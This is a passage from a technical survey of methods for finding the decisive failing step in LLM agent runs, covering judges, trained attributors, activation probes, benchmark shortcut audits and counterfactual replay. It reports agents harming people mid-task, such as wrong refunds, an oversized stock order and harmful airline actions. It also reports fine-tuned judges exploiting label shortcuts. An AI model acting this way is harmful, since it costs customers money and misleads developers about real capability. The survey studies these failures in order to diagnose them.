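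On 550 artificial runs with planted errors, AgentTrace ranked the right step first in 94.9%, and GPT-4 chose it in 68.5%. This is weak evidence that the graph is useful, because Wang planted 60% of the errors at step 2 or 3, and the position score alone found the right step in 87.3% of the runs. Wang argues that early decisions cause more damage than later ones in deployed systems too. That is plausible, but the median decisive step was 7 in the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, so a ranking tuned to these artificial runs would need new weights.

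Real traces would also make the graph harder to build. AgentTrace finds data dependencies by tracking references to variables, and Wang generated the runs from templates. When a real agent reads a price in a document and repeats it in a sentence two steps later, there may be no variable to track.

### Training a model to find the step

A developer could also train a small model specifically for failure attribution, but training one requires far more labelled failures than people can produce at nearly half an hour each. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore generated more than 2,000 labelled runs automatically, using six multi-agent systems.

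The labels for failed runs came from counterfactual replay. A language model that could see the correct answer went through each run from the start. At each step, it proposed a small correction, and the system reran everything that followed. The first step whose correction led to success became the label. For successful runs, the system corrupted a randomly chosen step and let the run continue. If the run then failed, the corrupted step became the label.

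They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that earn a higher reward. If t* is the labelled step and t̂ the model's answer, the reward is

R = f × [ ½ exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2) + ½ a ]

where f is 1 if the answer is in the required format and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the model names the right agent and 0 otherwise. An answer that is one step off earns 61% of the credit for the step, and an answer that is two steps off earns 14%. Partial credit makes training easier, because near misses would otherwise earn no more for the step than wild guesses.

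When the model was not given the correct answer, training raised its step accuracy on Who&When from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short runs and from 3.4% to 20.7% on the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model from 2025, scored about the same, at 38.8% and 19.0%. The best prompted models of October 2026 score well above both.

Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, independently tested the same trained model on all of Who&When and measured a step accuracy of 26.6%. This is lower than the original results, which work out at 32% without the correct answer and 36% with it.

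Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with fewer than 10 million parameters. It turns each step into a list of numbers, combines it with information from the steps before and after and from the acting agent's other steps, and gives every step a probability of being at fault. On test runs from an extended version of the AgenTracer data, it picked the labelled step 63.3% of the time. On Who&When, without further training, this fell to 20.1%, where random guessing would score about 14%. The two datasets have different agents and tasks. Their labels also differ, since AgenTracer's come from replay and planted errors and Who&When's come from human judgment. A developer who trains such a model on one agent's failures should therefore test it again before using it on another agent's.

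Even so, the small model's output was useful as a hint. Jiang and colleagues added its probabilities to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, and the large model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. Picking the correct answer whenever either model had it on its own would have given 42.4%. The large model presumably sometimes chose a step that the small one had ranked second or third.

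The number of planted errors available for testing keeps growing. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, each made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The labels also assign each error to one of 18 types. Records of such runs can reveal where the error was planted, so *BLADE* (2026) removes the revealing data before testing any method.

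### Reading the step from a model's activations

Zheng and colleagues asked whether language models hold information about the decisive step that is missing from their answers. As a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict something from those numbers. Zheng and colleagues took the activations x at the last token of each step and trained a probe to separate the labelled steps from the others:

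s(x) = w · x̂ + b

Here x̂ is x rescaled to a standard range, and w and b are weights learned from labelled runs. The probe scores every step in a new run and picks the highest-scoring one.

They tested seven small open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. On the short runs, the probe found the labelled step more often than the best of three prompts for every model. This was also true on the long runs. The smallest and largest models are both from the Qwen 2.5 family:

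| Model and runs | Best prompt | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, short | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 0.5B, long | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 7B, short | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 7B, long | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |

The last column is for a second technique, grafting, which changes the model's own answer. It works on attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. First, Zheng and colleagues look for heads that locate the decisive step. When the model is about to answer, each head h spreads its attention over the trace, and the share that goes to step s is

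α(h, s) = sum of h's attention to all the tokens in s

Each head's vote is in effect the step with the largest share. Zheng and colleagues keep up to five heads, choosing those whose votes most often match the labels on the training runs.

Next, they look for heads that write the answer, meaning those that contribute most to the step number the model is about to give, whether or not it is correct. In a new run, the locating heads vote, and the winner is step t̂. Zheng and colleagues then push the output z of each writing head towards that number:

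z ← z + β (‖z_last‖ / ‖v‖) v

Here v is the direction that most favours the number t̂, ‖z_last‖ is the size of the combined output of all heads in that layer, and β sets the strength of the push. Choosing the locating heads required labels, but grafting needs none for the new run.

For the 0.5B model, grafting did slightly better than the probe. For the 7B model, it closed about half of the gap between prompt and probe on the short runs but very little of it on the long ones, where the improvement from 7.1% to 10.7% is one run out of 28.

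Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain enough information to find the step but fail to express it. However, the probe was trained on labelled Who&When runs, while the prompted models saw no labels. Its advantage could therefore come from patterns specific to this collection, such as where in a run the labelled steps tend to fall or which agent the annotators tend to blame. Activations usually carry some information about a token's position, and in a run of at most ten steps, knowing the likely positions could help a lot. Zheng and colleagues do not compare the probe with a predictor that knows only the step number and the length of the run, so it is unclear how much of the probe's advantage comes from information about the failure itself.

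The researchers measured activations at two places in every layer, and the probe's score also depends on how they chose among these places. If they chose the one that did best on the test runs, the scores would be too high, especially with only 28 long runs.

### What a developer receives

Two methods with the same step accuracy can differ greatly in what they give a developer:

| Method | What the developer receives |
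|---|---|
| All-at-once or step-by-step judge | An agent, a step and a written reason |
| Binary search | A step |
| AgentRx | A step, one of nine categories, a short reason, and a log of broken rules with evidence |
| AgentTrace | A ranked list of steps |
| AgenTracer | Written reasoning, then an agent and a step |
| ASCon | A probability for every agent and every step |
| Probe or grafting | A step |

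A developer may know a failure's category, or the step where it occurred, and still not know which repair to make. For the refund run, AgentRx might assign the category "misinterpretation of tool output", which fits several of the repairs discussed earlier. The judge also often gets the category wrong. On τ-bench, the best variant matched the annotators' category in 40.2% of runs, compared with 25.3% for the plain judge.

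The log of broken rules is probably the most useful output for a repair, because a developer can check it without trusting the judge. For example, if an entry records that the agent opened a policy marked as withdrawn and quotes the relevant line, the developer can confirm this in the document store. A rule that catches a real fault could also go into the scaffold as a permanent check.

Written reasons can be just as specific. In one example from *AgenTracer*, a team of agents misidentified the region with the highest sales of infant formula. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6. The trained model wrote that the web-browsing agent had downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, an error that became apparent only at step 11. A developer could act on that, but it is one example that the researchers chose. Step accuracy and agent accuracy do not measure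 whether the reason is right. A judge that names step 2 gets full marks even if its explanation is mistaken, while one that correctly describes the wrong file but names step 3 gets none.

A developer with many failures can also count how often each agent is blamed instead of relying on any single verdict. Zhang and colleagues did this for the Magentic-One runs and found that the web-browsing agent received the most blame under all three prompting strategies, as it did in the human labels, even though none of the strategies had a step accuracy above 9%. Such a count can help a developer choose which agent to work on first, but it doesn't show what to change.

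## What agreement with labels does and does not show

Beating random guesses is a low bar for step accuracy, because labelled steps often cluster in one part of a run. If annotators mostly mark the last step, a rule that always names the last step will score well without using anything else in the trace. If researchers planted the errors, a judge may match the labels by recognizing how those errors are worded. A high score is evidence of diagnosis only after researchers have ruled out these simpler explanations.

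### Rules that use only a step's position

Naagarajan and Streif measured how often a guess based only on a step's position matches the label, using SILENT-Bench, their collection of airline and retail service runs. Most of the failed agents in it gave up, and by convention the label marks the step where they did. In three sets of failures by Llama agents, always naming the last step matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. A GPT-4o judge that read the runs did worse on all three sets.

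The rule's success comes from the labelling convention. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11%. On 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with the 42.5% that would be expected from random guessing. Both figures are high because many of the runs have only a few steps. The last-step rule also fails when agents do more damage. For a Qwen agent that took a harmful action in 15 of its 47 failed airline runs, the rule was right only 15% of the time.

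Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting a method's lift:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each candidate rule names the same position in every run, either the first, the middle or the last step. Choosing and scoring the best rule on the same runs would slightly inflate its score, so the researchers also repeatedly chose it on a random half of the runs and scored it on the other half. The results changed little.

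Two methods with almost the same accuracy can have opposite lifts. On the airline runs by the smaller Llama agent, a method that picks the step with the most unusual activations was right 53% of the time. The last-step rule was right 88% of the time, so the method's lift is −35 points. On the short runs in Who&When, RAFFLES, which pairs a judge with an evaluator, was right 51.6% of the time. The best of the three position rules, which names the first step, was right in 20 of the 126 runs (15.9%), so RAFFLES's lift is +35.7 points.

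A judge can read the runs correctly and still have a negative lift if it and the labels define the failure step differently. GPT-4o tended to pick an early cause where the label marked the point of giving up. Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of such differences with Mistral-Small-24B, an open model. When they explained the labeling convention in its prompt, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller Llama agent's airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger Llama agent's. About three-quarters of its errors on the smaller agent's runs had therefore come from a disagreement over what to label, though it still scored below the last-step rule on both sets of runs.

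Several published methods keep a clear advantage on Who&When after the correction:

| Method | Short runs | Lift | Long runs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% | 0 | 12.1% | 0 |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | +35.7 | 27.6% | +15.5 |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | +22.2 | 17.2% | +5.1 |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | 37.3% | +21.4 | 20.7% | +8.6 |
| CHIEF | not listed | | 29.3% | +17.2 |

Only the lifts above 15 points are statistically distinguishable from zero. The best prompting strategies from the original 2025 study showed no lift distinguishable from zero on either subset, and on the long runs they did worse than always naming the last step.

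Considering more position rules gives a higher baseline. Always naming the second step is right in 26.0% of the short runs, and the best fixed step for the long runs is right in 13.4%. The three methods with large lifts on the short runs still score well above 26.0%. The best prompted models of October 2026 also score well above the baselines on both subsets, even at the low ends of their 95% ranges.

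The methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves did less well, and none had a clear lift on agent runs. However, two small models that looked for the first wrong step in mathematical solutions had a clear lift in six of eight comparisons. This suggests that the correction can detect skill, and that finding the decisive step in an agent's run is harder than finding an error in a written proof or calculation.

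Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that flags a run as failed when the agent's activations are far from those in successful runs. It ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% when ranking by transcript length. But if only 5% of runs fail, a version that also uses text and tool errors would raise about three false alarms for every failure it correctly flagged.

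### Four tests for shortcuts

A method can beat every position rule and still take a shortcut, because the wording of a step may give the label away. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests for this:

- Input restriction: give a simple predictor only part of the run, such as the text of one step at a time. If it still finds the label, the benchmark contains a shortcut.
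- Cue following: move or reword the shortcut while leaving the error in place, and see whether the judge's answers change.
- Residual accuracy: score the judge only on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong.
- Aggregation: recompute the scores with another mix of failures or another metric, and see whether the ranking changes.

They applied the tests to three benchmarks, all of which rely at least partly on injected failures. *Who&When Pro*, the large collection of injected failures, replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then injects an error there. AFTraj, from *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), mixes injected and natural failures. *Aegis* (2025) injects errors into conversations between agents, and a judge has to name all the agents at fault.

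Xu and Gao restricted the input by training a classifier on the words and word pairs in individual steps. It scores each step without using the task or any other step, then picks the one with the highest score. They tested it on tasks that were not in its training data. In Who&When Pro's 311 runs by ALFAgent, which finds and moves household objects in a text game, the classifier picked the planted error every time from the agent's written reasoning alone. In 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, it did so 95% of the time. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found 59% of the ALFAgent errors.

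Many of these errors should be impossible to recognize from one step alone. In one run, ALFAgent is looking for a book and finds a drawer empty. At the next step, it reasons that "the book has been accounted for" and goes to the sofa to put it down. A reader has to check the earlier steps to know that this is false. The classifier instead relied on words such as "already", "so" and "now", which were common in the planted reasoning.

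Other planted errors can be recognized from the step alone. In another run, the agent argues that a CD can substitute for a cellphone because both are small handheld media devices. Xu and Gao's tests don't separate errors that a careful reader would spot in one step from errors that the planting process made recognizable. In either case, a judge can score high on these runs without comparing steps.

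The ALFAgent runs allow another shortcut. Who&When Pro plants an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and in these runs the agent's reasoning is missing from every later step. Always choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore matches the label in 310 of the 311 runs.

Xu and Gao used this gap for their cue-following test. They had a language model write a plausible sentence of reasoning for each later step, so that the reasoning ran to the end while the planted error stayed where it was. They compared zero-shot judges, which were prompted but not trained on the labels, with two small Qwen models fine-tuned on the labels. They trained each Qwen model twice.

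| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Points lost after adding reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, zero-shot | 51.4% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 31 to 36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7% to 100% | 98 to 99 |

Fine-tuning made the Qwen models depend on where the reasoning stopped. On a leaderboard, they would have beaten GPT-4.1 by 41 points. When the reasoning stopped at a different step, their wrong answers moved towards the end of the run but seldom landed on the new last step with reasoning, so counting only the answers that landed there would have missed the dependence.

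The zero-shot judges did not show this dependence. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly named the last step with reasoning in 361 answers, and none of those answers moved to the new last step. Rewording the reasoning at the planted error did not measurably change their accuracy either. Removing all reasoning lowered their accuracy by more than 40 points, so they did use what the agent wrote, apparently for its content. This is good evidence that a prompted judge's score on these runs does not come only from the known shortcuts, though a judge that scores below 60% still misses many errors.

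Testing on unseen tasks does not remove the problem for trained methods. *ReCast* splits Who&When Pro's 6,257 text runs so that no task appears in both the training and test sets, but Xu and Gao's classifier still picked up the cues under the same restriction. Training on planted errors can still help with natural failures. AgenTracer was trained partly on such errors and has a clear lift on the short runs in Who&When, which are natural failures. *Aegis* also found that training on its planted errors improved attribution on Who&When.

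### When the mix of failures picks the winner

AFTraj tests whether a judge can spot the decisive step as a run unfolds. After each step, the judge either lets the run continue or raises an alarm and names a step. Xu and Gao compared four zero-shot judges with two trained classifiers. One reads only the words of the current step, and the other is a probe that reads the activations of Qwen3-8B as it processes everything so far. The table includes the two strongest methods and the two that tied:

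| Method | All 163 failures | 55 natural failures | 108 injected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 62% | 31% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61% | 55% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 55% | 48% |
| Word classifier | 50% | 20% | 66% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 decisive steps, but only 36 of these were the same. GPT-4.1 found 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed, a residual accuracy of 57%, and missed 46 that the classifier found. In general, if G is the share of runs that only the judge gets right and L the share that only the simple predictor gets right, then

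judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L

On one set of 168 video-agent failures, GPT-4.1 found 27 of the 45 errors that a last-step rule missed, but it missed 39 errors that the rule found. Both numbers are needed to compare GPT-4.1 with the rule.

The activation probe comes first on AFTraj only because two-thirds of the test failures are injected. If injected failures make up a share w of the test, its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in percentage points is

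lead = 13.9w − 23.6(1 − w)

This is zero when w is 63%. The actual share is 66%, and with an equal mix, DeepSeek would lead by about 5 points. The natural column matters most to a developer whose agent fails on its own, and both trained classifiers do badly there.

Two features of the data weaken the comparison. All the coding failures are injected and most failures on open-ended agent tasks are natural, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. When Xu and Gao looked only at the 68 open-ended tasks in the test, the word classifier's advantage on injected failures shrank from 46 points to 12.5 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Also, the label for an injected failure is the planted step, whereas for natural failures Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had language models propose a decisive step and other model calls vote on it. Zero-shot judges may therefore do well on natural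 failures partly because they tend to agree with other language models.

A metric can hide a difference as easily as a mix can. The main score on Aegis combines precision, the share of blamed agents who really are at fault, with recall, the share of faulty agents whom the judge blames:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Xu and Gao tried blaming every agent in each of 600 conversations. This gave 37.8% precision and 70.2% recall, for an F1 score of 49.2%. Recall fell short of 100% because some names in the labels did not match the agents' names in the conversations. GPT-4.1, used as the judge, had 56.0% precision and 45.1% recall, for an F1 score of 50.0%. By F1, a developer would gain almost nothing from using the judge, but it named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone. Correcting mismatched capitals and spaces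 in the names raised GPT-4.1's lead in F1 to 4.3 points, while its lead in exact answers stayed above 19 points.

### How often people agree

A method's score also depends on how consistently people can apply the definition behind the labels. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the SymFail dataset from 536 failures by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds practised on shared examples, then independently marked the earliest event in each run where an error was actionable and connected to the failure. All three chose the same event in 73.9% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.9%.

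Based on these figures, two annotators agreed on the event about 81% of the time on average. A judge that matched an annotator's labels that often would agree with that annotator about as much as another annotator would. A much higher score could mean the judge had learned one annotator's habits.

This is far more agreement than the 16.2% in MP-Bench, probably in large part because SymFail's annotators shared a definition and had to choose one event. They may also have agreed more because the labelled event often came at the same position. Luan and colleagues' replay records imply that it was the third event in 46% of the runs. Always naming the third event would therefore match nearly half the labels, so a method tested on SymFail needs to be compared with a rule based on position as much as one tested on SILENT-Bench does.

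The annotators agreed much less about what had gone wrong. Besides the event, they chose a main symptom and any others that applied from a list of four, and all three gave the same complete answer in only 39.2% of cases. They had most trouble deciding whether an agent was repeating itself without making progress. A fourth annotator then reviewed the evidence and the others' notes and set the final label, which matched none of the three complete answers in 100 of the 536 cases. In 16 cases, the reviewer removed a symptom that all three had marked, so even unanimous annotators can be wrong, at least in the reviewer's judgment.

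A benchmark that scores only the step avoids most of this disagreement, but it does not score the description of the fault, which a developer often needs more than the step number.

### What a label score can support

If the online shop wants a judge to sort its refund agent's failures, its engineers could write down one definition of the decisive step, have two people label the same 50 natural failures, and compare the judge with both people and with the best position rule. If the judge agrees with each person about as often as they agree with each other, and far more often than the rule does, it can do the first reading of new failures. It will usually direct an engineer to the place where a colleague would have started. A public benchmark score can help the shop decide which judges to try if the score comes from natural failures and the judge has a clear lift.

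Even then, the score is evidence only about where people would look for the failure. The same judge may do badly when the agent or its tasks change, and people who share a definition can all mark a step that made no difference to the outcome. A high score also doesn't mean that the named step is a good place to intervene. The last-step rule matches 96% of the labels on one set of retail runs, but when Luan and colleagues resumed their own failed runs from the last event with an instruction to correct it, only 1.3% succeeded. To find out whether opening the withdrawn policy at step 4 caused the $90 refund, the shop has to change that step and let the agent continue.

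## How counterfactual replay works

Counterfactual replay tests an explanation of a failure by changing one step and rerunning what follows. If a developer suspects step t, the procedure is:

1. Record: during the original run, save every model reply and tool result, along with the task, the code and the settings.
2. Restore: bring the agent and its surroundings back to their state just before step t.
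3. Substitute: carry out a different action at step t and show the agent the result.
4. Continue: let the same agent finish on its own, k times from the same point, because its choices vary.
5. Compare: restore the run again, carry out the original action at step t, let the agent continue another k times, and compare the two success rates.

For the refund agent, the developer would run, say, five continuations in which the agent opens the current policy at step 4, and five in which it opens the withdrawn one again. The developer would then count how many in each group pay $120.

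### Restoring the run

Restoring an earlier state is easiest when the agent worked in a simulated world. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds a simulated back office for an online shop, where the same tool call in the same state always gives the same result. Its program starts from the initial state, repeats the recorded actions, and checks that every observation matches the record byte for byte before it changes anything.

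Coding agents allow something similar because they usually work in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) repeated the recorded commands in fresh containers and reproduced the return codes exactly in 707 of 708 runs. Return codes show whether a command succeeded, but not what it printed.

A developer can't restore a live website this way. SymTrace, which Luan and colleagues built to study the SymFail failures, instead restarts the real multi-agent system and feeds it the recorded results. SymTrace intercepts each request an agent makes to a model or tool and compares its position and content with the next entry in the record. It returns the recorded result if they match, without contacting the model or the website, and stops if they differ. At the chosen step, it adds any repair instruction to the request and sends it to the live model,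 and everything afterwards is live too. SymTrace doesn't need a copy of the system's internal state because the system rebuilds it by processing the same inputs. This works only if the system's own code is deterministic and the record includes every outside influence on it.

Luan and colleagues tested how often replay reproduces a failure when nobody tries to repair it. They replayed each of their 536 failures three times, and a judge decided whether the new run had failed in the same way. Replay reproduced the failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for full reruns from the beginning. It reproduced the failure in all three attempts for 52.4% of cases, compared with 41.4% for full reruns.

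The replayed part matched the record exactly every time, but about one replay in five did not reproduce the failure. One reason is that the chosen step and everything after it run live. In one case, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered the request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because it had received too many requests.

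In 71% of cases, SymTrace also reused only two or three recorded events, and in those cases replay beat full reruns by 9.8 percentage points. The advantage grew to 17.8 points with four to eight reused events and 25.7 points with nine or more. Judge errors explain a little of the remaining gap. A check of 72 judgments confirmed five errors, and in each one the judge had missed a genuine reproduction.

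### Why the original step needs a replay too

An agent may succeed on a second try without any correction, even with the model's temperature set to zero, which is meant to make it always choose its most likely output. When Gonuguntla restored coding runs at temperature zero and let the same model continue, its commands differed from the original in 50% to 96% of cases, depending largely on the model and how the server ran it. None of these 359 continuations changed whether the agent solved the task, but the agents solved at most 3% of tasks to begin with, so few outcomes were likely to change. In contrast, when Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new runs failed.

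A placebo replay, which repeats the original step, measures this chance of recovery. Canale and Soulis subtract it from the success rate after the changed step:

score = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the original action at step t, a′ is its replacement, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. They use k = 5 and report the score in percentage points.

In one of their tasks, a customer asks for the compensation due on late deliveries. The agent has to work out the amounts, pay the refunds and email the customer. It took 44 steps and failed, and the automatic check found only one fault: the required email was missing or incomplete. Several language models then each proposed one replacement action. Four of the proposals were:

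| Step | Replacement | Successes after the change | Successes after the original | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

For the email, the score is 100% − 20% = +80 points. For the changed refund, it is 0% − 60% = −60 points. The refunds had passed the check, so this diagnosis probably replaced a correct payment with a wrong one that the agent could not take back. The placebo replay with the original refund succeeded three times out of five because the agent wrote the email again and got it right those times. Without the placebo, the diagnosis would have scored zero, and a developer could not have told that it made things worse.

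Five continuations is a small sample. If the two emails were equally good and six of the ten continuations succeeded, a split as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur by chance one time in 21. For the refund, all three successes would fall on the same side by chance one time in six.

The placebo has to start from the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery changes during a run. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from when they restarted it at its first irreversible action. It succeeded 3.5% of the time on average from that action, but 27.7% of the time when they restarted it at random steps.

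### Keeping or regenerating the later steps

Some methods keep the recorded steps that came after the change instead of letting the agent continue. This takes less compute and is less random, but it wouldn't work for the refund run. Even if the agent opened the current policy at step 4, the recorded step 8 would still deduct 25%, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the policy made no difference.

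The recorded steps can stop matching the new run almost immediately. Gonuguntla switched coding agents to another model about 30% of the way through their runs. On average, only the first 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps matched before the new run diverged. When the same model continued, 27% to 74% matched, so randomness accounts for some of the divergence but not most of it.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, compared the two approaches on agents that answer a question through a series of searches, called hops. They altered one fact in the documents found at a known hop, let the agent continue, and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. They then used each approach to look for the altered hop. Both approaches repeat the search for one hop at a time in clean documents, starting with hop 1, and select the first hop whose repair leads to the right answer.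 One keeps the evidence from all the other hops fixed and generates a new answer, while the other has the agent redo every later hop.

| Altered hop | Failed runs | Correct with later hops frozen | Correct with later hops regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 88% | 92% |
| 2 | 51 | 59% | 14% |

In one run, the agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a joint commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. It found Indonesia at hop 1, East Timor at hop 2 and the president's name at hop 3. Pothuru and colleagues then replaced "East Timor" at hop 2 with "Chris Harrison", and the agent could no longer name the president. The frozen method correctly traced the failure to hop 2, while the regenerating method traced it to hop 1, which had no error.

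This is probably because the altered fact existed only in the recorded run and not in the document collection. When the agent continued from hop 1, it searched again at hop 2, found the true text and answered correctly. A placebo replay from hop 1 would probably have succeeded too, ruling out that hop as the cause of the failure, but Pothuru and colleagues had not yet run one.

Freezing can also make the method attribute the failure to the wrong hop. If a false fact at hop 1 makes the agent search for the wrong thing at hop 2, correcting hop 1 leaves the useless result of hop 2 in place. The answer may stay wrong, in which case the method attributes the failure to a later hop. A frozen replay tests whether the recorded evidence would support the right answer after one correction. A developer who wants to know whether the agent would have reached that answer after the correction needs a regenerated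 replay with a placebo.

Freezing is more useful for testing new code against an old mistake. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that replays chosen calls from the record and runs the others live. In one simulated incident, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 of stock and the model orders the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the mistaken order and runs the trading tool live with a new limit, to see whether the limit blocks the order. However, each recording tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the new safeguards in six incidents, and no test built from the recordings could have detected 110 of them.

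### A causal model of a run

Shah's Causal Agent Replay gives these experiments a common mathematical form. It treats a run as a structural causal model, which describes a system as a set of variables and the mechanisms by which earlier ones produce later ones. At step k, the agent reads a state sₖ, which consists of its prompt, tool descriptions and message history. It takes an action aₖ and receives an observation oₖ. The run τ ends with an outcome y:

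aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ)  and  y = Y(τ)

The first formula means that the model π draws its action at random, with probabilities that depend on what it has read. Y is the developer's rule for scoring the run. An intervention, written do(·), changes one part of the model and lets the mechanisms produce everything that follows. Shah defines five. For the refund agent at step 4, a developer could:

- force the action, by making the agent open the current policy
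- replace the observation, by returning the current policy whichever document it opens
- edit the history, by adding an instruction to check dates
- switch to another model from this step on
- resample, by letting the same model choose again from the same state.

The second, third and fourth interventions resemble lasting repairs to the document store, the prompt and the model. Replay can therefore help a developer compare possible repairs on one run before building any of them.

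If a developer resamples step 4, the agent may open either policy, but in a placebo replay it opens the withdrawn policy again and makes new choices only from step 5. With the success rates assumed earlier for the refund agent, resampling would succeed 60% of the time and the placebo 30%. The 30-point difference is the effect of the agent's choice at step 4.

Shah instead compares the resampled runs with the failed run. This makes harmless early steps look important, because resampling one of them also gives the agent another chance at every later step. To correct for this, Shah blames the latest step with a detectable effect, but a placebo at each step would be a more direct correction. Shah has not measured the method's accuracy on real failures, and the demonstrations used mock tools.

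### Looking for the smallest repair

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test specific corrections instead of resampling. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections, and a step counts as causally responsible if any of them leads to success:

CRS(i) = maxₖ success(τ with step i replaced by proposal k)

CRS stands for causal responsibility score, and success is 1 or 0. If several corrections work, CausalFlow keeps the one with the highest minimality:

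minimality = (m / L) × (1 − d / 2L)

Here m is the number of positions where the old and new steps have the same token, L is the length of the longer version, and d is the difference in length. A small edit shows what was wrong more clearly than a rewrite does, and developers can use the pair of steps to train a model.

The formula is sensitive to where a word is added, though. Suppose the refund agent searched for "shop refund policy" and each word is one token. Adding "current" at the end gives a minimality of 3/4 × (1 − 1/8), or about 0.66. Adding it at the beginning shifts every other word by one place, so nothing matches and the minimality is 0.

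Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on arithmetic, programming, web research and medical browsing. On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41% of failures, with an average minimality of 0.82. A simpler method, in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80% but made larger edits, with an average minimality of 0.68.

On both kinds of browsing task, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, so many of the 555 repairs did not come from a real replay. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether this was also true of the arithmetic tasks, so only the 201 programming repairs clearly came from real replays. A manual check of 30 repairs from each browsing benchmark confirmed 91% of the web research repairs and 86% of the medical ones.

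The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the answer was withheld, the repair rate fell by 21 points on web research and 6 points on medical browsing, but it hardly changed on arithmetic and rose on programming. Some of the web research repairs may therefore have worked by giving the agent the answer instead of correcting its mistake.

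CausalFlow has no placebo, and it requires only one successful attempt to count a correction as a repair. Wherever a sampled model continues the run, this rule would tend to count lucky recoveries as repairs. If an agent had a 5% chance of recovering from any point, whatever the correction, three attempts at each of ten steps would produce at least one apparent repair 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰).

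### The limits of replay

Replay cannot reverse a refund that the agent has already paid, and letting the agent continue could send a second one. Developers therefore need a simulation or a sandbox, a safe copy of the system, for any tool that moves money, deletes files or contacts people. Replaying recorded results avoids repeating these actions but does not recreate the changes they made. If SymTrace returns the recorded message that a tool created a customer account, the account does not exist in the restored system, and a later live step may fail to find it. Luan and colleagues did not exclude cases that depended on such changes.

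A restored run may also lack hidden state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Restoring that position made every copy match the original run. Comparing restored copies only with one another can therefore miss an error that they all share. The experiment does not show that the omission would mislead a diagnosis, because a fixed script chose the actions and the final grade never changed.

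In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) found a case where hidden state changed what happened next. They re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The printed output, database changes and verdict all matched the original in 42 runs, or in 68 if they reset the random number generator before each step. Most of the difference came from the printed text of login tokens. But one run passed every check under both methods and still had different login states. When the researchers then ran the same short program in both restored copies, it created a playlist in one and got a permission error in the other. A developer testing a repair could mistake such an error for a failed repair.

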